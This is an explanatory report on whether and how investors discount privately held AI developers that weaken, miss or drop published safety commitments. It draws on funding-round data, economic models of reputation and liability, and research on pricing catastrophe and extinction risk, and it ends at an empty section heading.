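# How Investors Respond When Privately Held AI Developers Weaken Their Safety Commitments

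## Who funds AI developers and what counts as weakening a safety commitment

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Since 2023, most of them have published safety promises about what they will test for before a release, what safeguards they will put in place and, in some cases, when they would hold a model back. Most of these promises began as voluntary, and several developers have since loosened or missed them. These companies also need outside money on a scale that few firms ever have, which gives their investors leverage over them that outside critics lack. It is hard to establish whether investors use that leverage when a developer goes back on a promise, because the leading developers had no public share price for most of this period.

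### How a private developer raises money

A private company raises money in funding rounds, selling new shares to investors it chooses rather than on a stock exchange. One or more lead investors usually negotiate the price and terms with the company, and the other participants accept them. AI developers raise money repeatedly because their computing costs far exceed their sales. Press reports collected in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) put OpenAI's chip and data-centre commitments at more than $665 billion in July 2026, and its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of September.

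The headline figure from a funding round is the post-money valuation, which is the price per new share multiplied by the company's total number of shares, including the new ones. Anthropic (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The investors bought about 7% of the company, and the price per share they paid was used to value the rest.

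In its autumn 2026 funding round, OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By 25 October it had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American investment firm Coatue leading the round, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). It closed on the first $11 billion at that valuation on 6 November, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's previous round, in March, had valued it at $852 billion, so this was not a down round, meaning one at a lower valuation than the round before. Bad news in the nearly two weeks between the report of the lower price and the arrival of the first money could have changed the price only if one side had reopened the deal.

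Privately held developers get a new valuation a few times a year at most. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* lists Anthropic's valuations as $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May 2026. The gaps range from about three and a half months to six months.

Between funding rounds, some information comes from secondary sales, in which employees or earlier investors sell shares they already own. The company receives none of the proceeds but usually controls these sales, because its agreements with shareholders restrict who may sell and to whom. Large developers often organise the sale as a tender offer, in which they arrange the buyers, announce a price, and let eligible holders sell up to a limit. In October 2025, for example, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion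 of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

### Who buys the shares, and who sells them

Venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia buy shares to sell them later at a much higher price. A venture fund typically has about ten years to return cash to the pension funds, endowments and other institutions that invested in it, so it needs the company to go public or find a buyer within that time. The fund normally receives regular financial information, sometimes a board seat, and preferred shares, which are paid out before ordinary shares if the company fails or is sold for a low price. In the largest rounds, venture firms now invest alongside hedge funds and mutual fund managers such as T. Rowe Price and Fidelity. OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks in its March 2026 round, The Paypers reported.

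Strategic investors want a commercial tie as well as a return. AI developers spend much of the money they raise on computing power, which Amazon rents out, and AI chips, which Nvidia sells, so either company can recover part of its investment as sales. Strategic investors have no fund to wind up, so their investment horizon depends on the business relationship. They also supply most of the money. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) puts Amazon's share of OpenAI's March round at $50 billion and those of Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, at $30 billion each, which together make up 90% of the total. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. A safety commitment that delayed both would delay that money, so OpenAI has a financial reason to avoid such a delay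 whatever Amazon thinks about safety. Microsoft, another strategic investor, joined at least four of OpenAI's earlier rounds and owns roughly 23% of the company.

Sovereign investors are state-owned funds, such as Singapore's GIC and Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX, which concentrates on AI. They have no fixed date for returning capital, and some also serve national aims, such as attracting data centres or securing access to the technology. GIC led Anthropic's February 2026 round with Coatue after investing in the previous one, and described its repeat purchase as part of a "lifecycle investment approach" (GIC, 2026). In principle, such a fund has more reason than a venture firm to care about harm that might occur fifteen years later. But it may have less influence, because the United States reviews foreign investments in sensitive technology for security risks, and a fund can pass that review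 more easily if it takes no board seat and gets no access to technical information.

These groups overlap, and so do their portfolios. At least ten investors, including MGX, Coatue, Dragoneer, Blackstone and Fidelity, appear both in Anthropic's published list for its February 2026 round and in the list for OpenAI's March round in Tarre's *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (2026). If customers left one developer over a broken promise and moved to the other, an investor with stakes in both would lose on one holding and gain on the other, and so would have less reason to punish the first developer than an investor with a stake only in that developer.

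Developers pay staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which staff sell for cash. Employees often look only as far ahead as the next date when the company lets them sell, and they have few formal rights beyond ownership. They know more than any buyer about what happens inside the safety teams, but heavy employee selling after a controversy would still be weak evidence of alarm, because people also sell to buy houses and pay taxes. A stock-exchange listing loosens the company's control over these sales but does not end it immediately. Anthropic's staff, for example, could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

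### Which developers are private in December 2026

OpenAI is still private. On 8 June 2026 it said it had submitted a confidential draft of the registration document that US companies need before a listing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). By November the plan was to list in 2027.

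Anthropic was private until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Everything its investors did before that date therefore counts as evidence about a privately held developer.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, no longer exists as a separate investment. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired it on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX then went public in June, raising $75 billion, a record that Anthropic's listing broke, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes. The AI business has since changed its name twice and now trades as SpaceXSI. Its owners do have a daily share price, but it is the price of rockets, satellites and AI together. At the values in the merger, a 5% fall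 in the worth of xAI would have taken only 1% off the combined company. Google DeepMind poses the same difficulty in a stronger form, since it is one part of the listed company Alphabet, and so do the AI teams at Meta.

### What counts as backsliding

In this report, a safety commitment is a developer's published promise about testing, safeguards, staffing, or the conditions for delaying or withholding a model. Developers make these commitments in their own safety frameworks, in joint pledges to governments, or in announcements about a research team. General statements of concern about AI risk do not count, because it is unclear what would break them. Safety backsliding means weakening, missing or quietly dropping a commitment, and it takes four forms.

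A developer can weaken a safety commitment by revising its text. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it tests for severe risks, and added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such revisions are public and dated, but they often strengthen some provisions while loosening others, so readers can disagree about whether the commitment as a whole has become weaker.

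A missed deadline is less open to dispute. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that May deadline and published its framework only in August. Investors' responses to missed deadlines are hard to study because no announcement marks the date, and the lapse becomes news only when somebody notices it.

A developer can also weaken a commitment by withdrawing resources from it without changing its wording. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team one fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote on leaving that it had at times struggled to get computing power. Outsiders can rarely see budgets, so they tend to learn of such withdrawals months later, through resignations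 and leaks.

The fourth form of weakening is acting contrary to the written commitment. In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a report on it about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. Disputes over wording are common in such cases, and they can now have legal consequences. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for those that do not. An investor could reasonably worry more about a breach of that law than about an openly announced revision.

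A safety controversy is any public episode that casts doubt on a developer's safety conduct. Backsliding is one source, and accidents are another. In July 2025, after an update to its behaviour, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies to users of the social network X. An accident can happen to a company that has kept every promise, and it does damage that investors can begin to estimate at once, such as lawsuits, lost customers and regulatory attention. Backsliding does little immediate damage. It may even save money or bring a release forward, while raising the chance of an accident later. The two can push a share price in opposite directions, so a study that pools them could find an average effect near zero even though each moves the price.

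Leadership disputes also need separate treatment. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, many observers read the event as a fight over safety, but the board did not announce a change to any safety commitment. Investors stood to lose the management and much of the staff, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would value a written commitment in a safety framework. Some episodes fall into more than one category. The end of OpenAI's control team in 2024, for example, involved both a withdrawal of resources and the departure of two senior scientists.

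### Discount, reward or no response

Investors who learn that a developer has weakened a safety commitment can respond in three ways. They can value the company less because they expect lawsuits, regulation, staff departures or lost customers, value it more because they expect faster releases and lower costs, or ignore the change. Each response is defined relative to the price the company would have fetched without the episode, rather than its previous price, so a valuation that doubles after a controversy is compatible with all three.

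| Response | In a new funding round | In a secondary sale | In a listed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | A lower price than the company would otherwise have got, or the same price with more protection for the buyers | Buyers bid less than before, with no other news to explain it | A fall beyond what market movements explain |
| Reward | A higher price than otherwise, or weaker protection for the buyers | Buyers bid more, with no other news to explain it | A rise beyond what market movements explain |
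| Ignore | The same price and terms as otherwise | Bids do not change | No movement beyond the usual daily noise |

It is hard to know what an AI developer's valuation would have been without a safety controversy. Between February and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $900 billion, excluding $65 billion of new cash, which is compound growth of more than 0.8% a day for 105 days. Suppose investors had marked the company down by 5% over a safety controversy in those months. Without the controversy, the valuation would have been about $947 billion. The discount would have cost shareholders about $47 billion, but that equals only about six days of growth. Nobody outside the negotiation could have known whether the $900 billion price included such a discount, or a reward of similar size.

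A daily share price makes investors' reactions easier to detect, but small ones can still be missed. If a share commonly moves by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, a 1% fall on the day of a controversy doesn't prove that investors reacted to it, even though that fall is worth $10 billion for a company valued at $1 trillion. Evidence that investors ignored a controversy can therefore only rule out a discount above some threshold, and that threshold is high for a private developer whose value doubles within months.

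Even if weakening a safety commitment truly has no effect on the price investors pay, there are several possible explanations. Investors may not have heard about the change. They may have expected it, so the earlier price already reflected their doubt that the company would keep its promise. Or they may have judged that the gain from faster releases roughly offset the added risk. Private funding records also tend to understate investors' objections, because a round needs only enough willing buyers to fill it. An investor who declines to invest over safety affects the price only if the company has to lower it to find a replacement.

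## What a safety promise is worth to an investor

To an investor who cares only about returns, a safety promise is worth whatever it adds to future profits, minus its cost. Extra weeks of testing delay a new model's sales, and safety teams use staff and computing power that could go into products. In return, business customers may trust the model with more of their work, researchers who care about safety may join or stay, and the company may face lighter regulation and fewer lawsuits. This reasoning works for ordinary commercial harm, such as a chatbot leaking data, but it has to change for damage greater than the company's total value.

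A developer can charge more for a model that customers trust to be safe, even when nobody blames the developer for accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot on it. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the damage. A safer model lowers the agency's expected costs, so the agency will pay a higher fee for it. But the two sides bargain over the fee, and the developer keeps only part of the benefit. If $6 million of extra testing would save customers $10 million but bring the developer only $5 million in fees, the developer would not do the tests, although it and its customers would together gain $4 million. Tsoy concludes that developers may therefore invest less in safety than would maximize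 the industry's total profit. The main analysis includes only one developer, so it doesn't account for customers who move to a safer rival.

Keeping a safety position can also put customers off. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic later warned prospective shareholders that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

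### When weakening a promise pays

Weakening a promise raises a company's value when

S > p × L

Here S is what the company gains by weakening the promise, p is the probability that outsiders find out, and L is the loss if they do. S includes lower costs and the profit from earlier releases. L includes lost customers, the higher pay needed to attract staff, fines, lawsuits and stricter regulation. S and L are in today's money.

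Suppose a developer worth $500 billion promises to let outside experts test each new model before release, then quietly stops. It saves $2 billion on staff and computing power and earns $4 billion more from earlier releases, so S is $6 billion. If the breach comes out, the company loses $7 billion in profit from departing customers and spends $2 billion more on pay and $3 billion on legal and regulatory costs, so L is $12 billion. The table shows the result for two values of p.

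| | 30% chance of discovery | 60% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from weakening the promise (S) | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Loss if outsiders find out (L) | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $3.6 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Change in the company's value | +$2.4 billion | −$1.2 billion |

At a 50% chance of discovery, the expected gain from a breach becomes an expected loss. Even in the first case, news of the breach could lower the company's value by up to $12 billion, or 2.4%, if investors had suspected nothing. Investors can therefore punish a breach that had a positive expected value when the managers committed it. The prospect of a markdown deters managers only if the markdown's size multiplied by its likelihood exceeds the gain they expect.

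The chance of discovery depends largely on who is looking. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) presents a game in which developers choose whether to spend extra on safety, and journalists tell users which developers did. Journalists who do not investigate give random recommendations, so users cannot tell safe developers from unsafe ones, and the safe ones gain nothing from the extra spending. *Trust or Check?* (2026) presents a related game in which users deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose how often to check its system. Checking takes effort, so a user with a long run of good experience has reason to check less often, which makes a developer that later cuts corners less likely to be caught.

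A company that openly publishes a weaker commitment can't expect the change to go unnoticed, so p is close to 1. But L is probably smaller, because the company hasn't deceived anyone and customers can adjust their contracts in advance.

### What a discount requires

Several conditions must hold before an investor lowers its valuation of a developer for breaking a safety promise. First, the investor has to know about the breach. Investors with a board seat or regular access to management may learn of it before the public does, while others usually have to wait for a resignation or a leak.

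The investor must also think the breach is financially material, meaning likely to affect the company's cash flows or a reasonable investor's decision. In the invented example, breaking the promise changes the company's value by about half a percent at most. An investor who expects that value to double within a year could reasonably spend their time studying sales forecasts rather than the promise. Promises about severe risks are especially easy to dismiss as immaterial because the accident they guard against has not happened.

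Even a material breach may not count against the company that committed it. If several developers loosen their rules within a few months, an investor may conclude that competition forced them to, and lower its valuation of all of them or none. Developers make a similar argument about their own conduct. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration document by Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic will not slow its development on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. A company that slows down alone loses some of its customers to rivals.

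Finally, the investor needs somewhere else to put the money. Cash is always available, but a fund that has told its clients it will own the leading AI developers has only a handful to choose from. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most institutional investors would in effect hold the whole group. Such investors have little reason to compare safety records, since they intend to buy every developer in the group.

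### Reputational losses and moral penalties

Investors may pay less for a company after misconduct for two reasons. One is reputational loss, in which customers, staff or suppliers no longer trust the company and offer it worse terms. This lowers its expected profits, so even an investor who is indifferent to safety will pay less. The other is a moral penalty, in which some investors accept lower returns elsewhere to avoid owning the company. Its expected profits may not change, but it has to sell its shares at a lower price to attract the remaining investors.

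Suppose that investors expect a company to be worth $1 trillion in five years and require a return of 20% a year. They will pay about $402 billion for it today. If distrustful customers reduce its future value by 5%, the price falls to about $382 billion. If customers stay but enough investors avoid the company that it has to offer a return of 21% a year, the price falls to about $386 billion. The price falls by a similar amount in both cases, although the business is damaged only in the first.

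A moral penalty as large as one percentage point is unlikely. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculated how much divestment by socially conscious investors raises the return that a shunned company must offer. They used three inputs: such investors held less than 2% of American stock market wealth, they avoided about a quarter of companies, and the returns of shunned and acceptable companies moved together very closely. Other investors therefore needed little extra return to buy the shunned shares, and the required return rose by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. That would lower the price of the company in the example by about $74 million, from $402 billion. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

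Those figures describe listed shares, which anyone can buy. Private shares have fewer eligible buyers, so a refusal to invest might have more effect. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) mentions a review of earlier research which found that divestment had little or no lasting effect on listed shares but could affect the valuations of other kinds of asset.

In their own model, few investors would join a boycott. Each company can pay a fixed cost to stop harming the public, and each investor gives some weight, possibly zero, to other people's welfare. Selling shares achieves little because selfish investors buy part of what the others sell, so only investors who care a great deal about others will sell. If even they would not pay most of the clean-up cost themselves, nobody divests and no company changes. Voting works better when most investors care even slightly, since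 a shareholder with a tiny stake in many companies loses almost nothing by voting for the cleaner option. That result assumes a binding vote on the question, and selling works better than voting if most investors are purely selfish.

Reputational losses can be much larger, but their size depends on who gets hurt. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found large losses only where the wrongdoing hurt people who dealt with the company, such as its customers and investors. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, found no significant reputational losses for breaches of environmental rules. This is probably because a factory's customers get the same product whether or not it pollutes a river, so they have no reason to demand a lower price unless they care about the people downstream.

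Some of an AI developer's safety promises protect its customers, and others mainly protect strangers. A business that runs its customer service on a chatbot suffers directly if the developer stops testing for data leaks, and it will want a cheaper contract or another supplier. If the developer instead stops testing whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the danger falls mostly on strangers, and the chatbot works as well as before. So reputation gives developers the least reason to keep their promises about the most severe harms. Staff are a partial exception, because some researchers choose an employer for its safety work and would leave or ask for more pay over a risk to people outside the company.

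### Extreme winners and replaceable investors

Two features of venture investing make a discount even less likely. One is that a few investments produce most of the profit. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns.

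Investors are also poor at predicting which companies will succeed. At one large and successful venture firm, the scores that partners gave companies when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. Turning down a good company can cost far more than backing a bad one. The venture firm Bessemer passed up the chance to invest in Google. Sequoia, another venture firm, invested $12.5 million in 1999, and by 2005 its stake was worth more than $4 billion.

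When most of the expected return comes from a small chance of a very large gain, an investor may even prefer a riskier company. Suppose a stake has a 10% chance of returning twenty times the money invested, a 40% chance of returning just the original sum and a 50% chance of returning nothing. The expected return is 2.4 times the money. If the company then drops a safety promise to release models faster, and this raises the chance of the large gain to 11% and the chance of losing everything to 55%, the expected return rises to 2.54 times.

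The argument is weaker for the largest AI developers. An investor who bought into Anthropic at $965 billion could not repeat Sequoia's result, because a 320-fold gain would value the company at about $309 trillion, more than twice the world's annual economic output. An investor who hopes at best to double or triple their money should care more about a 5% discount than a start-up's early backers do.

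A popular company can also replace an investor who walks away if its round is oversubscribed, meaning investors have offered more money than it wants to take. If a developer seeks $10 billion and receives offers of $25 billion at its asking price, investors offering up to $15 billion in total can withdraw over a broken promise and the developer will still sell every share at that price. Berk and van Binsbergen argue more generally that refusing to fund profitable projects changes little, because other investors step in.

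Investors are harder to replace when a round depends on a few very large investments or when demand is weak. Hardly anyone else could have invested as much as Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank did in OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI lowered its target in autumn 2026, which suggests that it could not find enough buyers at the price it first sought. An investor who pulled out then would have had more influence than one who pulled out of an oversubscribed round.

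### Why broken promises might still be expensive

The inequality above can understate the loss, because a breach can also damage investors' trust in management. Buyers of private shares rely heavily on management's own figures and forecasts. If managers drop a public promise once it becomes expensive, investors may doubt their private assurances too. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the loss of trust after discovery takes another 2% off the company's value, adding $10 billion to L. Even at a 30% chance of discovery, the expected loss is now $6.6 billion, which exceeds the $6 billion gain from breaking the promise.

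This reasoning applies better to a promise dropped in secret than to one revised in public. It can also lead to the opposite conclusion, since some investors will see managers who abandon an expensive commitment as putting shareholders first.

Patient investors have a further reason to object. *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital, which a company can lose and then try to rebuild. Such capital is worth more to an owner with a longer horizon. If a reputation for safety brings in an extra $1 billion of profit a year, an investor who counts only the next five years and requires a 20% annual return will value it at about $3 billion. One who counts twenty years and requires 8% will value it at nearly $10 billion. The impatient investor could still sell to the patient one at the higher value, but only if the buyer believes that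 the reputation will last.

A company's legal form can make that belief easier to hold. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance those returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its directors therefore have legal grounds for keeping an expensive promise. Investors who see the safety reputation as an asset should welcome that, while those who see safety mainly as a cost should pay less for its shares.

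Anthropic does not seem to have assumed that new shareholders would be of the first kind. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. Lawyers' caution might explain some of that.

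## Whether investors can price a small chance of catastrophe

Some safety commitments guard against accidents that would do more damage than the developer is worth. Shareholders would not pay for most of that damage, because limited liability means they can lose no more than they invested.

Suppose an AI developer will be worth $1 trillion unless its model causes a catastrophe, which has a 1% chance of happening and would do $10 trillion of damage to other people. Suppose also that courts would hold the developer liable for all of it. If the catastrophe happens, the developer hands over everything it owns, its shares become worthless, and the victims bear the remaining $9 trillion.

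| | Shareholders | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss at a 0.5% chance | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Value of halving the chance | $5 billion | $50 billion |

If a safety programme that halves the chance of catastrophe costs $20 billion, shareholders are $15 billion better off without it, although society would gain $30 billion from it. If the damage were $100 trillion, the programme would be worth $500 billion to society but still only $5 billion to shareholders. The example also overstates how much victims would receive. Most of an AI developer's value lies in profits that investors expect it to earn later, and a bankrupt company would probably never earn them, so much less than $1 trillion would be available to pay victims.

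A rational investor would pay less for a developer that became more dangerous, because a catastrophe could wipe out the investment, but the discount would be small. If the developer drops a commitment and its chance of ruin rises from 1% to 2%, its value should fall by about 1%, whether the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion or $100 trillion.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a party that cannot pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In his model, a person spends x on precautions, which lowers the probability of an accident, q(x). The best level of precaution for society minimizes

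x + q(x) × harm

But a person who must pay for any accident they cause, and who is neutral about risk, minimizes

x + q(x) × assets

A person whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause spends too little on precautions, and spends nothing if their assets are small enough. They also take up dangerous activities too readily. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

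The problem is less severe when companies are liable only for negligence. Suppose the safety programme in the earlier example costs $8 billion. If the developer is liable for every accident, the programme saves shareholders only $5 billion, so they will not want it. If courts instead excuse developers that take proper care, and count this programme as proper care, paying for it removes the whole $10 billion of expected liability. Shareholders will then support it, but not a programme costing more than $10 billion, even though society would benefit from one costing up to $50 billion.

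A negligence rule also needs a standard of proper care, which courts have barely begun to work out for AI. A developer's published safety commitments could become evidence of what it considered proper. That would give investors a reason to dislike ambitious commitments, which are harder to meet.

### Estimating the odds

Investors price hurricanes and loan defaults from long records of past losses. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of the example, and investors can learn very little from a short record without one. After four years without a catastrophe, the yearly chance could still be as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the yearly chance was below 1% would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace them every few months.

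Investors can't get the probability they need from experts. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan reports. Others think the chance is negligible. These estimates concern AI in general, so an investor would still have to work out how much of the danger came from one company and how much a particular promise reduced it. One investor might think that dropping a promise adds 0.01 of a percentage point to the chance of ruin, another might think it adds a full point, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The first should take $100 million off the value of a trillion-dollar company, and the second should take off $10 billion.

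### Bets that nobody can collect

In most markets, an investor who spots a danger that others have missed can profit by selling the endangered asset and buying a safer one. This does not work when the danger is human extinction. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, so she sells her shares in a developer and buys shares in a railway. If AI does kill everyone, both holdings are worthless. If humanity survives, the railway may do better or worse than the developer, but for reasons unrelated to extinction.

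Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show formally that extinction risk does not change the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same future date. A chance e that nobody will be alive to use the money multiplies both prices by 1 − e, which cancels when one price is divided by the other. The relative price therefore depends only on what investors expect if people survive. A developer could greatly increase the risk of extinction without its shares becoming any cheaper relative to other companies' shares.

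The argument is weaker for disasters that people and markets survive. An investor who had bet against the developer could then collect if the exchange reopened and the bank on the other side of the bet was still solvent.

### Extinction risk and interest rates

Extinction risk could still affect how much people save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it should therefore show up in real interest rates, the returns on lending after inflation. People who expect to be dead soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect AI to make them rich. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the simplest version of their model,

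r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which rises with the chance that they will not be alive for it. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to the real rate.

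They have better evidence on how real interest rates respond to expected growth than on how rates respond to extinction risk. Using forecasts from up to 89 countries, they found that when expected growth over the next decade rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the variation in rates. For extinction risk, they rely on studies of how individuals respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people plan less for a future they may not see, but they do not show that bond investors respond to a danger shared by everyone.

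Long-term real interest rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first set out the argument in an online post. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year American real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years. He still thought this was within the historical range and far below what investors would demand if they expected explosive growth soon.

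By August the rate was around 3%, which analysts quoted in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) mainly blamed on heavy borrowing by technology companies and governments. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because it raised expectations of growth. Brooks (2026) disagreed in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, because a sharp fall in AI shares that November had hardly moved long-term yields. He thinks government deficits explain the rise. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the rate, too little to detect among so many other influences.

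Other evidence casts doubt on the theory. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the theory, yields should have risen if news of faster progress had made investors more worried about extinction or more hopeful about growth.

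The releases may have reassured investors. Using a simplified model, Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release would then have had to cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, these cuts would total nearly three points. If reassurance were the whole explanation, investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year, which is hard to believe of the bond market in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find the size of the effect surprising and discuss other explanations.

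Several of those explanations imply that faster growth need not raise interest rates. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most work raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe lending falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains in this model can go to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds grow poorer and save more. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) question whether falling yields mean lower expected growth. They suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer and its borrowing cheaper.

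These objections mostly concern growth. Chow and colleagues accept that growth might leave rates unchanged, for instance if people judge their income only against their neighbours', but maintain that extinction risk would still raise rates. Even so, interest rates do little to discipline a particular developer, because a rise could mean that investors expect either a boom or a disaster, and it increases borrowing costs for careful and reckless companies alike.

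### Owners of the whole market

An investor who owns shares in thousands of companies has more to lose from a catastrophe than one who owns only the developer. Suppose a fund holds 1% of every listed company, including the trillion-dollar developer. If a catastrophe made the developer worthless and left the other companies with $4 trillion of the $10 trillion in damage after any compensation, the fund would lose $10 billion on the developer and $40 billion on the rest. Halving a 1% chance of that loss is worth $250 million to the fund. Its share of the $20 billion safety programme is $200 million, so it should favour the programme. An investor with the same stake in the developer and no other shares would pay the same $200 million for a benefit of only $50 million.

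This gives diversified funds a reason to vote for safety but hardly any reason to pay less for the developer's shares, because selling their stake would leave their other holdings as exposed as before. Investors also have a personal reason to want a lower risk of extinction, but buying or selling a few shares will not noticeably change that risk. Many of the people who fund private developers are also poorly diversified, since venture funds concentrate on a few companies and employees often have much of their wealth in one.

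Catastrophe risk can also lower a share's price because investors want extra compensation for holding an asset that collapses when they are already poor. Some economists explain the high average returns on shares this way, pointing to the danger of rare disasters such as wars and depressions. If a disaster cut people's consumption by a quarter, an extra dollar would be worth about three times as much to them as in normal times, under one fairly strong assumption about how much they dislike risk. A 1% chance that a developer's shares would become worthless in such a disaster would then lower their price by about 3% rather than 1%. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction has no such effect on shares relative to bonds, because it destroys the value of both.

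Some AI disasters might make AI shares more attractive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote largely to Chen's specification, models a sudden advance in AI that makes the economy richer but the typical household poorer. AI companies prosper in that event, so households buy their shares as insurance. When the chance of such an event is 1%, the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares is roughly twice that of other shares. Adding a risk of extinction narrows the gap. If the model is right, a developer that neglects the harm its products do to workers could see its shares rise.

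### Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon

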